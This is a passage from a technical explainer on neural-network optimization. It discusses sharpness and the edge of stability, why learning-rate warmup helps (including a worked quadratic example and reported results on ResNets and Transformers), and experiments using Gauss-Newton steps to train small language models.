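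These results may also explain why line searches have done well in earlier minibatch studies. Sharpening is weaker with small batches, and a line search on one minibatch tends to choose a larger step than it would on the full loss. The step size may therefore end up near the edge of stability by accident.

### Warmup

At σ near 2, the tuner's step sizes rose early in training, much as they do under warmup, the common practice of starting with small steps and gradually increasing them. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) explains warmup as a way to keep instability mild. A step size far above 2/S makes training diverge, but one slightly above it causes a mild instability that moves the weights to a flatter region. Raising the step size slowly keeps it close to 2/S, so the sharpness S can fall along with 2/η.

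In their clearest example, a Wide ResNet without batch normalization diverged within three steps at a step size η of 0.1. When they instead raised the step size from zero to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness gradually fell and the network trained successfully. In other models, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warmup, even when they changed the warmup's length. They used minibatches and momentum, for which 2/η is only a rough threshold.

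If this explanation is right, starting from flatter weights should help as much as warmup. Gilmer and colleagues compared warmup with three methods for choosing better initial weights:

| Network without normalization | Accuracy with 1,000 steps of warmup | Accuracy with better initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 97.1% (MetaInit) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% (Fixup), 76.0% (MetaInit), 76.2% (GradInit) |

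Warmup made no difference to the standard ResNet-50 or to the Wide ResNet with batch normalization, which had low sharpness throughout. By contrast, a Transformer without layer normalization started with a gradient of length around 10²⁰. Warmup alone was not enough to train it, so Gilmer and colleagues also had to shrink the initial weights to a quarter of their size and limit the length of the gradient.

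Sharpness at initialization was not a reliable guide for choosing the step size. Several models started with sharpness below 2/η, where η is the step size, and still diverged because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. One was the Wide ResNet with MetaInit, whose initial weights were chosen to lie in a flat region of the loss.

Kalra and colleagues also saw preconditioned sharpness drop during warmup, which extends the pattern to AdamW. But sharpness can also fall without instability. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, bound the curvature by a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. As the loss falls, so does the bound, and the safe step size rises. They prove that the resulting schedule converges faster than a fixed step size under this condition, and it matched tuned linear warmup on language and vision models. *Why Warmup the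 Learning Rate?* (2024) reviews a different proposal for Adam, in which warmup gives the optimizer time to collect reliable gradient statistics before it takes large steps.

### Warmup on a fixed quadratic

Warmup can help even if the curvature never changes. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) shows this for gradient descent on a fixed quadratic. When the step size is just below the stability threshold, the error along a sharp direction flips sign at each step and shrinks very slowly. The smaller steps of warmup remove this error much faster but slow progress along flat directions.

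Take eigenvalues of 20 and 1 again, with a starting error of 0.1 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. The final step size is 0.099, just below the limit of 0.1. One run uses it from the start, and the other reaches it in ten equal increases:

| Step | Loss without warmup | Loss with warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.162 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.0025 |

The run with warmup is behind at step 10 but far ahead at step 30. Topollai and Choromanska observed the same kind of reversal between stable runs of language models with up to 350 million weights. Their best runs used warmup for 23% to 39% of the 128,000 steps. The warmup that gave the lowest loss was often far longer than needed to prevent divergence, so preventing early instability can't be the only benefit of warmup.

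They also used this tradeoff to derive a formula for the loss, which they fitted to the first 32,000 steps. The warmup lengths chosen with this formula for later stopping points gave losses averaging 0.0016 above the best tested, while a warmup of about 10% of training gave losses 0.0126 above the best.

Another option is to control the curvature instead of the step size. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that loss spikes in large Transformers coincided with surges in preconditioned sharpness, mostly during warmup, and that this sharpness increased with depth. They therefore start training with some layers passing their input through unchanged, and activate those layers gradually once the step size starts to fall. This widened the range of stable step sizes without slowing convergence.

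### Full Gauss-Newton steps

All the step-size rules above multiply the whole update by one number. The quadratic model can also be used to set a separate step size for each eigenvector. Newton's method moves the weights by −H⁻¹g, which takes them to the model's stationary point. Along the i-th eigenvector, this step is −gᵢ/λᵢ. If λᵢ is negative, the step goes uphill along that eigenvector, so a common alternative replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

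Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much such steps could help language models with 45 and 150 million weights. G is far too large to store or invert, so they found each step by training on a local model:

1. Build the Gauss-Newton quadratic of the cross-entropy loss at the current weights.
2. Run Muon on this fixed quadratic for many small minibatches.
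3. Move the real weights toward the result, using a line search on the real loss to decide how far to go.

Every run started from a checkpoint that AdamW had trained on 5% of the usual number of tokens. For comparison, a variant called GN-prox-linear replaced the quadratic with the true cross-entropy loss of the linearized network.

With very large batches, the 150-million-weight model reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 Gauss-Newton steps. SOAP, a strong optimizer that approximates curvature layer by layer, needed 292 steps, and Muon needed about 16 times as many steps as Gauss-Newton. A version of Gauss-Newton that built a separate quadratic for each layer and ignored how the layers interact took 78 steps, so most of the useful curvature information was within layers.

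These step counts leave out the computation within each step. Each Gauss-Newton step used 240 million tokens and about 1,800 steps of Muon on the local model. The runs took 15 to 30 days, compared with two or three days for ordinary AdamW and Muon. Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon, run with the same small minibatches, as an upper limit on their method's performance. The Gauss-Newton method's advantage is that it can use very large batches. With batches of 120 million tokens and a fixed budget of 3 billion, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, it did about as well as SOAP.

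GN-prox-linear reached nearly the same losses as Gauss-Newton, and Abreu and colleagues conclude that higher-order terms of the loss may not be critical for fast convergence. However, this comparison tests only the higher-order terms of the cross-entropy function. Both methods linearize the network, so the experiment can't show whether including the network's own curvature would help. Keeping the full cross-entropy loss did make the steps safer, since GN-prox-linear worked without a line search while Gauss-Newton needed one to converge stably.

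### Why Gauss-Newton steps can succeed where greedy step sizes fail

A greedy step size is the same in every direction, so a sharp direction can slow progress along a flat one. If the larger eigenvalue in the two-dimensional example rises from 20 to 2,000, each step under the 1/S rule removes only 0.05% of the error along the flat direction, down from 5%. A Gauss-Newton step becomes shorter along the sharp direction but still removes all the error along the flat one. This difference matters in language models because, as Meterez and colleagues found, most of the remaining improvement lies in flat directions.

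The line search in the Gauss-Newton method is also greedy, so choosing step lengths greedily is not always harmful. It is most harmful when the sharpest direction limits progress in all the others. Abreu and colleagues compared losses but did not test whether their method also causes runaway sharpening, so the method may still raise the sharpness without slowing down as much.

A quadratic model also needs less accuracy to give a useful step than to forecast training. Meterez and colleagues found that a quadratic built early in training soon stopped predicting the loss of the real run. Abreu and colleagues built a new quadratic after every step. Each one only had to lead to weights with a lower real loss, and didn't have to follow the path of any other optimizer.
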